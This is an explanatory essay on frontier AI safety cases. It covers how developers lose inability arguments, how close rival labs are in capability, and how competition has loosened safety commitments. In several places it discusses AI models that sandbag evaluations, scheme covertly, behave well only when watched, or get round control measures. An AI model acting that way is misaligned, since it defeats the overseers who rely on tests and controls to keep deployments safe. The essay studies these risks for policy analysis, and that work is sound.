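# When competing frontier AI developers lose their safety arguments at the same time

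## What an inability argument is, and how a developer loses it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into the computers that run a power grid. For years, developers could simply answer that the model wasn't capable enough. Researchers call this an inability argument. It holds only while models stay weak in the relevant ways. Because the leading developers tend to reach similar capabilities within months of one another, several of them may lose the argument in the same period.

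People who study AI policy disagree about what would follow. Some expect safety standards to fall across the industry, while others expect the companies to hold back together. Still others think governments would have to set the limit, or see no need for a joint halt.

### The safety case

An inability argument is normally part of a larger document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other industries adopted them after a series of accidents cast doubt on the older practice of checking a design against a list of rules.

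Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In their sample case, the developer must show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims which, if true, together imply it. The evidence for these claims includes test results, expert consultations and reports from people hired to attack the system. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and for how long. The sample case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps). Once actual gains reach that amount, the developer must write a new case.

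By convention, a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe. So if the developer loses its argument, the system is "not shown to be safe", which is a weaker statement than "shown to be dangerous".

Critics think that safety cases mostly produce false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. A further difficulty for AI is that nobody can currently measure a risk of one in ten million per year.

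### From failed tests to absence of danger

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out a full inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). Their top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They kept it qualitative because they think a numerical estimate would seem more rigorous than anyone can make it. The claim concerns the bare model, since an inability argument has to hold even if every safeguard is gone.

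An inability argument begins with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The worry is that the AI model raises this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer needs to examine only the easiest attacks that would still do unacceptable harm, reasoning that an AI model too weak for those is unlikely to manage anything harder.

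The developer can't test a model by letting it attack a real power station, so it next chooses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The developer also needs a pass mark. Ideally, it has real novices and apprentices attempt the same challenges to find out what score corresponds to useful help.

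Then the developer runs the evaluation. It must try hard to make the model succeed, because a low score after a lazy attempt shows very little. It varies the prompts, supplies tools, and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on examples of the task. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of it.

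Stripped down, the inference goes like this:

- If the model could lift a novice to apprentice level against real infrastructure, it would reach the apprentice score on the proxy tasks.
- It does not reach that score, even with serious effort to draw out its abilities.
- Therefore it cannot lift a novice to that level.

The argument is logically valid, so any doubt must be about its premises. The conditional fails if the tasks leave out something that matters in real attacks, and Goemans and colleagues point out that evaluators under commercial pressure have a motive to choose tasks the model does badly on. The claim about the score fails if someone else can get better performance from the model than the evaluators did. A state intelligence service, for instance, may have a private collection of software flaws to train it on. The usual remedy is a margin of safety, which means setting the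 pass mark well below the dangerous level so that moderate errors don't overturn the conclusion.

The developer also has no proxy tasks for kinds of attack that nobody has seen before, so testing cannot cover them. For these, the template relies on watching for new attacks after release and being ready to take the model offline. This approach is poorly suited to a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, since nobody can recall the copies.

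In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument of this type about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both top human-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests showed its model Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on at least one of them. Six outside reviewers spent three months on the case. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises the case's clarity but disputes the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. It cites a faulty 2024 update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated 2 billion dollars or more in the UK alone, with no stealth involved. Its other example, a 2012 trading error at Knight Capital that lost over 460 million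 dollars, falls below the reviewers' own threshold of 1 billion dollars for severe harm. The CrowdStrike example seems fairly robust to simple objections, because if an accident through a privileged channel can do that much damage, a hostile model with the same access presumably could too.

The reviewers also raised a point that applies to every inability argument. The developer is working to build the abilities whose absence the argument relies on, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful. The argument therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a statement of what observation would invalidate it.

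### Two ways to lose the argument

Developers try to supply that statement in their safety policies by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger protection. A May 2025 Anthropic report describes one of the company's thresholds as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to strengthen protections in two situations that are easily confused: when a model had reached the threshold, and when the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

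In one of them, the model really has become capable. OpenAI's Astra is a clear example. OpenAI's policy has a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which a model meets if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did, so it can no longer make an inability argument about Astra and cyberattacks.

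In the other situation, the tests are no longer informative, either because they have become too easy or because they never tracked the danger well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives biology as the example. Its models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them isn't a strong argument that the risk is high either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long trial in a real laboratory to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out before the trial finished.

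The two ways of losing the argument can look the same from outside, since in both the developer stops saying that its model is incapable. Astra even moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold". But they call for different responses, because better tests might restore an argument that a developer lost to ambiguity but won't restore one that it lost because the model has the capability.

### What the loss leaves open

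As set out above, a dangerous model would pass the tests, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample proxy task in which the model must score above 50 per cent on a set of questions about bioweapon development. A model could do that and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory with the wrong equipment.

Anthropic acted on this distinction when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It applied its stronger protections while saying it had not determined whether the model needed them, and it kept the option of removing them if later tests showed the model was below the threshold.

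Harder tests also leave a gap. AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. That is much stronger evidence than a quiz score, but the simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder noted, so the result left open how the model would do against a well-protected company.

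Losing the inability argument also does not mean that releasing the model is unsafe, because the developer can try to make a different argument. Clymer and colleagues explain four kinds of argument with the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or if a credible head of security vouches for the arrangements (deference).

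In a control argument, or safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable and claims that protective measures, such as input and output filters, monitoring, and limits on access, stop it from causing harm or being used to cause it. This takes more evidence than an inability argument because the developer must show that neither users nor the model itself can get round the measures. A red team (people paid to attack the system) has to be about as inventive as the real adversaries. The developer also has to keep the weights secure, since a thief could run the model with every filter removed. If the filters fail, a capable model can do harm that an incapable one could not.

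In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause harm even if it had a clear opportunity. The developer needs evidence about how the model behaves in circumstances that no test included, and must rule out that the model behaves well only when it expects to be watched. Clymer and colleagues thought this would probably require fundamental research advances. In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers to judge whether another system is safe. The developer must make a full trustworthiness argument for the advisers and also show that they judge safety at least as reliably as human experts do.

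Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments strong in the confidence they can give but weak in how far they extend to more powerful systems. They rated control arguments somewhat better at extending to such systems. But *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) warns that control claims also become hard to justify once a model is about as capable as human experts, because the red team can no longer be sure of thinking of everything the model might try. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that none of the alternatives to inability arguments had well-established methods, and that developers would come to depend on them just when the stakes had risen.

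Developers have made safeguards arguments anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model meets the Critical threshold and cites strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. Whether such protections are good enough depends on each company's engineering, so the answer for one company doesn't carry over to another.

### When several developers lose it together

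If only one developer has lost its inability argument, its rivals' models are still too weak to cause the harm. If that developer delays its release, the public won't have access to the capability for a while. If it releases the model, the danger depends on one set of safeguards, and regulators and outside testers can concentrate on that company.

Now suppose that four developers have lost it. A delay by any one of them does much less to keep the capability out of reach, because customers and attackers can turn to the other three. Attackers will also look for the model with the weakest protection. Suppose, for illustration, that each company's safeguards have a 5 per cent chance of failing seriously in a given year, and that the failures are independent. The chance that at least one of the four fails is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. Each company could truthfully report a risk of 5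 per cent while the public faced nearly four times that. A safety case for a single model has no obvious place for this combined risk, since it covers only one system and one developer's decisions.

The situation is not far-fetched. In May 2026 AISI reported that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had completed its 32-step network attack.

How the companies lost the argument also affects how well they can persuade others to act. If their models have plainly become capable, they have a shared finding to present to governments and one another. Anthropic once hoped that when its models reached its thresholds, it could take the evidence to other companies and governments and press them to act. By 2026 it reported that this mostly hadn't happened, and gave as one reason that its own uncertainty about whether models had passed the thresholds weakened its case to outsiders. If several companies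 have all lost the argument because their tests are uninformative, they may have little evidence to show anyone who doubts the danger.

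## How close together the leading developers reach dangerous capabilities

Developers count as losing their inability arguments simultaneously if they lose them within a few months of each other, because a company deciding whether to hold back a model will look at what its rivals are about to release. The question is whether the leading developers are that close.

Dangerous abilities are hard to compare across companies, so it helps to start with general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

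### The gap between the leaders

In the data Epoch used for its September 2026 analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7. At a rise of 14 points a year, the 0.77-point gap between them is equivalent to about 20 days. A 2-point gap would be equivalent to roughly seven weeks.

Even 20 days is more precise than the data allow. Epoch's 90 per cent intervals are 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and they overlap too much to tell from the index which model was ahead.

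The other large developers are further behind. The table shows each one's best score up to 13 August 2026 and when it first released models scoring above 154.5 and above 155. Moonshot is a Chinese company.

| Developer | Best score | Points behind the top | First above 154.5 | First above 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | 0 | 5 Feb 2026 | 16 Apr 2026 |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 0.8 | 11 Dec 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 |
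| Moonshot | 157.3 | 5.2 | 16 Jul 2026 | 16 Jul 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 157.1 | 5.4 | 19 Feb 2026 | 13 Aug 2026 |
| xAI | 156.2 | 6.3 | 12 Aug 2026 | 12 Aug 2026 |
| Meta | 155.2 | 7.3 | 5 Aug 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 |

At 14 points a year, Google DeepMind's deficit equals about four and a half months of progress, and Meta's a little over six. Those gaps are large enough to matter. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete in tests by METR, another research organisation. If that relationship still held, Meta's best model could complete tasks only a little more than a third as long as Anthropic's could.

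The last two columns show what these gaps could mean for safety arguments if, purely for illustration, a model became dangerous once it scored above 154.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all have lost their inability arguments within ten weeks, between December and February. The other three would have followed within four weeks of one another in July and August.

Raising the danger line by half a point, to 155, delays Anthropic's date by ten weeks, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98. It delays Google DeepMind's by nearly six months. Half a point is well inside the margin of error for any of these models. So the index supports the claim that the leading developers pass a given level within months of one another, but it can't reliably show the order, or whether a particular company will be eight weeks or eight months behind.

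### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

Epoch's September data shows the same 17 changes, but in eight of them OpenAI replaced its own model, so "changed hands" slightly overstates the turnover. OpenAI held the lead for seven months from April 2025 and for another six from December 2025. Google DeepMind led twice, for 16 and 23 days.

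A developer can lead for a long time by a small margin. In July 2025, in the middle of OpenAI's seven months in the lead, xAI released Grok 4, which scored within a point of OpenAI's best model. The size of a lead matters more than its duration in determining whether developers lose their safety arguments at the same time, because a rival only has to reach the dangerous level, even if it never takes the lead.

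The record of which developer led also changes as Epoch adds data. In the figures behind its May 2026 analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, which would have put Google DeepMind in first place for two weeks from 19 February 2026. By September, Epoch had lowered its estimate to 154.6, and Google DeepMind no longer held first place in that period. The 2-point revision is more than twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

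The gaps in the August snapshot may also have changed since then, because rankings shift quickly. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* ranks that model second of 155 at its release in February 2026 and 37th of 240 later that year, when the best score on the index had reached 173.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind, but estimates of the gap depend on the method. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

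That method favours the followers. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent record-holder that was not significantly better. It counted the two as level if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of statistical re-runs of the index. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

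Epoch gives two reasons to think the true gap is even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the comparison can leave out their most capable ones.

The figures for China are similar. Epoch AI reports that US companies have built every model at the frontier of the index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The two comparisons overlap a good deal because the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish weights for many of their models. But in the September data, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about level with Google DeepMind's best model and above every model from xAI or Meta.

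Cyberattack skills allow a more direct comparison, because AISI has run the same tests on open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

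For open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag seems to have shrunk. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, based on its own evaluations.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may have widened again since then. AISI cautioned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight developers would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a cyber index. That figure and AISI's come from different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable.

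A model half a year behind the leader can still do damage, because attackers only need one that is good enough for the job. Epoch also gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### From general ability to a specific danger

All of this uses general ability as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, and the two are only loosely related. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low on the general index while being very capable in its own field. Epoch's cyber index includes many tests that the general index leaves out.

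DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 149.2 on the general index, comfortably above the 146.9 of Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on AISI's simulated network attack. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled in that test because they lacked the hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan, and general index scores can't be used to distinguish the two explanations either.

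Missing models are a more serious problem. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the network attack, but it has no score in Epoch's September data. Anthropic's best listed model at the end of April 2026 was Claude Opus 4.7, at 155.9, while OpenAI had just reached 161.7. Someone relying on the index would have put Anthropic about five months behind OpenAI. But in April, models from both companies made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen.

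Progress on one skill can also be abrupt. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on it without production safeguards, against 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026. Since one new model can improve that much, a rival three weeks behind on the general index could be much further behind on hacking, or ahead.

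### What developers have declared

Each developer's statements about its own thresholds matter most for a safety case. The table lists some of those statements alongside results from outside testers. It omits Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, but that doesn't mean they have ruled out any of these dangers.

| Domain | Developers' statements | Outside tests | Timing of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, May 2025: stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without a finding that it needed them | AISI, December 2025: models beat PhD-level experts on some laboratory questions | Not settled by these statements |
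| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, August 2026: cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical threshold; September 2026: Astra meets it | AISI, spring 2026: models from Anthropic and OpenAI finish the same simulated attack | Close together for two developers on outside tests; staggered for open-weight models |
| Automated AI research | No crossing listed | None listed | No sign yet of a shared loss |

Three things make a table like this hard to read. One is that companies set their thresholds in different places. A company with a lower threshold for cyberattacks than OpenAI's Critical one would declare a crossing earlier with the same model. Some warnings don't refer to a comparable threshold. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly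 as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI's first warning about Astra came the same month, but that doesn't show the two models were equally capable.

The dates and order of companies' declarations also depend partly on how much doubt each company will tolerate. A less cautious company than Anthropic, with a model identical to Opus 4, might have waited for firmer evidence before strengthening its protections. Several declarations close together could therefore mean that companies had copied one another's caution rather than that their models had improved at the same time.

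Finally, Epoch and AISI both measure lags by release date, but companies have their models before the public sees them. Suppose one developer finishes a dangerous model in January, another finishes its own in March, and both release in April. Outsiders will record a simultaneous crossing, although for two months only one company had the capability. Release dates can also overstate the lag, if two companies finish together and one holds its model back.

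The evidence for a near-simultaneous loss is strongest in cyber. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's end-to-end attack simulations, weeks after Mythos Preview, so two rivals reached the same measured level close together on a test that neither of them ran. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. This doesn't prove that both companies lost their inability arguments that spring, because the simulated network had no active defenders and OpenAI declared the Critical threshold met only for a later model. Open-weight developers are 4 to 7 months behind on AISI's tests, so they would lose the argument later, though perhaps within the same year.

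The timing is harder to judge for biological and chemical weapons. AISI reported in December 2025 that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. If that is true of models generally, several developers would have struggled at about the same time to argue that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. However, the finding doesn't include dates for each company, and one precautionary statement from Anthropic can't show when its rivals reached the same position.

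The little evidence available suggests that developers have not lost their inability arguments for automated AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still treats full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever more capable successors) as preventable, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent it. However, one chief executive's essay is weak evidence about a whole industry. A developer could also set its threshold well short of full self-improvement, and then lose its inability argument while people were still doing much of the research.

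## The view that a shared loss lowers everyone's standards

Suppose a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to help with a serious cyberattack, and two of its rivals are about to be in the same position. It could withhold the model until it has a convincing safeguards argument, which might take months. On the most pessimistic view, the developer and its rivals will all release their models with whatever protection they have.

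A developer that stops alone loses revenue it needs to train its next model, and perhaps staff and influence over regulation. The public gains little, since attackers can turn to its rivals' models. So a developer that cares only about profit has reason to go ahead, and so does one that worries about catastrophe and believes it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it.

The argument is much stronger when rivals are close. A developer with a year's lead could delay the arrival of a dangerous capability for most of that year by waiting, but if two rivals are three weeks behind, waiting delays it by about three weeks. Formal models of racing give a more careful account of the incentives, but the informal argument has already changed company policy.

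Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related forecast in January 2025 in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. By a high-assurance safety case, he meant an argument that outsiders can audit and that shows a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He thought it very unlikely that any company would make one if AI able to transform the world arrived within about four years. The company would need security good enough to stop a determined state from stealing the model weights, and strong evidence that its models weren't scheming. He expected neither to be ready in time, even with help from earlier AI systems. He also doubted that a company without such a case would slow down on its own. This is one researcher's judgment about systems more powerful than today's, so the events of 2026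 can only test it indirectly.

### Anthropic's old promise and its replacement

Anthropic has adopted this reasoning more openly than any other developer. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it publicly promised not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe until it had protections that kept the risk acceptably low. Several developers, including Anthropic, had made a similar pledge at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

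Anthropic's promise always allowed for an exception, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from GovAI, traces how that exception widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could lower its protections if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

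In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped the promise. It blamed a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and everyone ends up worse off. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

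Williams and Freund report a further justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration could oblige it to add very costly protections or even pause.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
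|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its existing protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe, by using the model or stealing it |
| Helping skilled teams make novel weapons | Apply equally strong protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument, extended to well-resourced teams, probably with security able to resist theft by states |
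| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access | Report on the models' capabilities, the monitoring and the remaining risk | A strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating research, starting with AI research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, and published reports with outside review | A strong argument that neither states, company insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

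Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide standard for known weapons and for sabotage. It does not say the same of automated AI research, although it thinks such research could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

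- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are demonstrably safe.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must delay until its own protections are at least as good.

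It also promises to try seriously to match any rival's better protection if it could adopt that protection at similar cost, but it does not promise to delay while it does so.

A simultaneous loss would probably trigger neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay. The companies would be level, so Anthropic wouldn't have the clear lead that one promise requires. The other promise doesn't apply if even one competitor can't make a strong safety argument, and at least one probably couldn't. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise's conditions are met. And because it currently defines "highly capable" in terms of AI research, a model whose only dangerous abilities were in biology or cyberattacks wouldn't trigger either promise.

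Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without changing these promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which the company called a clarification. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, adjusted the research threshold. A model now meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. If AI tools sped up research enormously but other factors kept overall progress constant, Anthropic would not treat the acceleration test as met. The company is also preparing a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

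The timing of the February rewrite fits the pessimistic view fairly well. The old policy's lower research threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain how it had mitigated the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The rewrite removed both the threshold and the obligation.

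This doesn't prove that one led to the other, and Anthropic had already committed to publishing reports on sabotage risk for its most capable new models. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. So far, then, Anthropic has lowered only its promises about future models, which is weaker evidence for the pessimistic view than a cut in current safeguards would be.

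### Marginal-risk clauses

Anthropic formerly had a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has already released a comparable model without them. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, such as a world without AI models. Measuring it is often sensible, and other industries do so. For example, one principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

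Using a competitor's product as the baseline is much less common. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

They compared the frameworks in force in October 2025, and the clauses differ a good deal.

| Developer | What triggers the clause | What it permits | Conditions |
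|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms this | Lower required safeguards for that capability | No meaningful rise in overall risk; OpenAI admits the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival and shares information to support that claim |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Its model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security | A lower security level | None in the clause |
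| Meta (February 2025) | The catastrophe in question could happen without Meta's particular model | Meta doesn't classify the model as critical | None in the clause |

OpenAI's clause is the hardest to use, because OpenAI has to confirm the facts about its rival and stay stricter than that rival. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a broader clause, under which its adoption of safety protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that clause in September but still held that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

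Meta's approach differs because the comparison is part of the threshold. On a literal reading, if two companies release equally capable models, the catastrophe doesn't depend on either one, so neither model would count as critical. If all developers lost their safety arguments at the same time, that definition could exempt every one of them. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta applies it in practice.

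In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced its own clause with a reporting requirement. If it thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish an account of how its models and protections compare with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report, but these requirements don't limit how much risk they can approve.

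### How copying a rival can raise the total risk

Companies defend these clauses by saying that their own strict safeguards achieve little once a rival has made a capability available. Williams and colleagues reply that before relying on this argument, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't add much risk.

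A company can easily misjudge how it compares with its rival. It may overestimate the rival's model because it relies on press releases, or underestimate the rival's safeguards because many are invisible from outside. Either mistake leads it to relax its own safeguards when it shouldn't. If it makes the opposite mistake, it keeps the safeguards it has. Mistakes therefore tend to lower standards across the industry, even if companies err equally often in both directions.

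Whether relaxing standards adds much risk depends on the harm. For deliberate misuse, it adds nothing only if attackers already know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by combining two models. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a second could double that chance.

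One company's decision can spread to its competitors. Suppose developers A, B and C have equally capable models, and each one's safeguards have a 2 per cent chance of failing seriously in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one serious failure that year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent.

1. A hurries out a release with weaker safeguards, which have a 10 per cent chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure rises to about 14 per cent.
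2. B reasons that attackers can now use A's model, so its own strictness is pointless. It relaxes to 9 per cent, remaining more protective than A, as a clause like OpenAI's would require. The total is now about 20 per cent.
3. C can point to two less careful rivals, and relaxes to 8 per cent. The total reaches about 25 per cent.

A's decision added about 8 percentage points to the risk, and B and C added another 11 between them when they followed, even though they stayed more protective than A. B and C would have been right if every attacker chose the least protected model, because the risk would then have stayed at A's 10 per cent whatever they did. For misuse, the risk is probably between 10 and 25 per cent. For accidents and loss of control, the reasoning of Williams and colleagues suggests a figure closer to 25 per cent.

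Standards can also slip through a series of small changes. Suppose each of the three companies relaxes its safeguards once a quarter, each time accepting a 5 per cent rise in total risk as too small to matter. After a year, the twelve decisions have raised total risk by about 80 per cent (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). Unless a regulator or some other body tracks the total, people may not notice the increase.

Some incentives discourage companies from lowering their standards. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. A company that recognises a danger, installs protections and later weakens them may also struggle to persuade a court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues acknowledge these points. In their brief, they explain how the clauses could lower standards but do not report a case in which a company invoked one.

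### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

If Anthropic was never going to pause, it gave up little by dropping the promise. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and the exit had made the promise conditional for years. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exit, which would tempt it to claim it was adding very little risk even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They were critical at first but came to prefer the last option, because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow.

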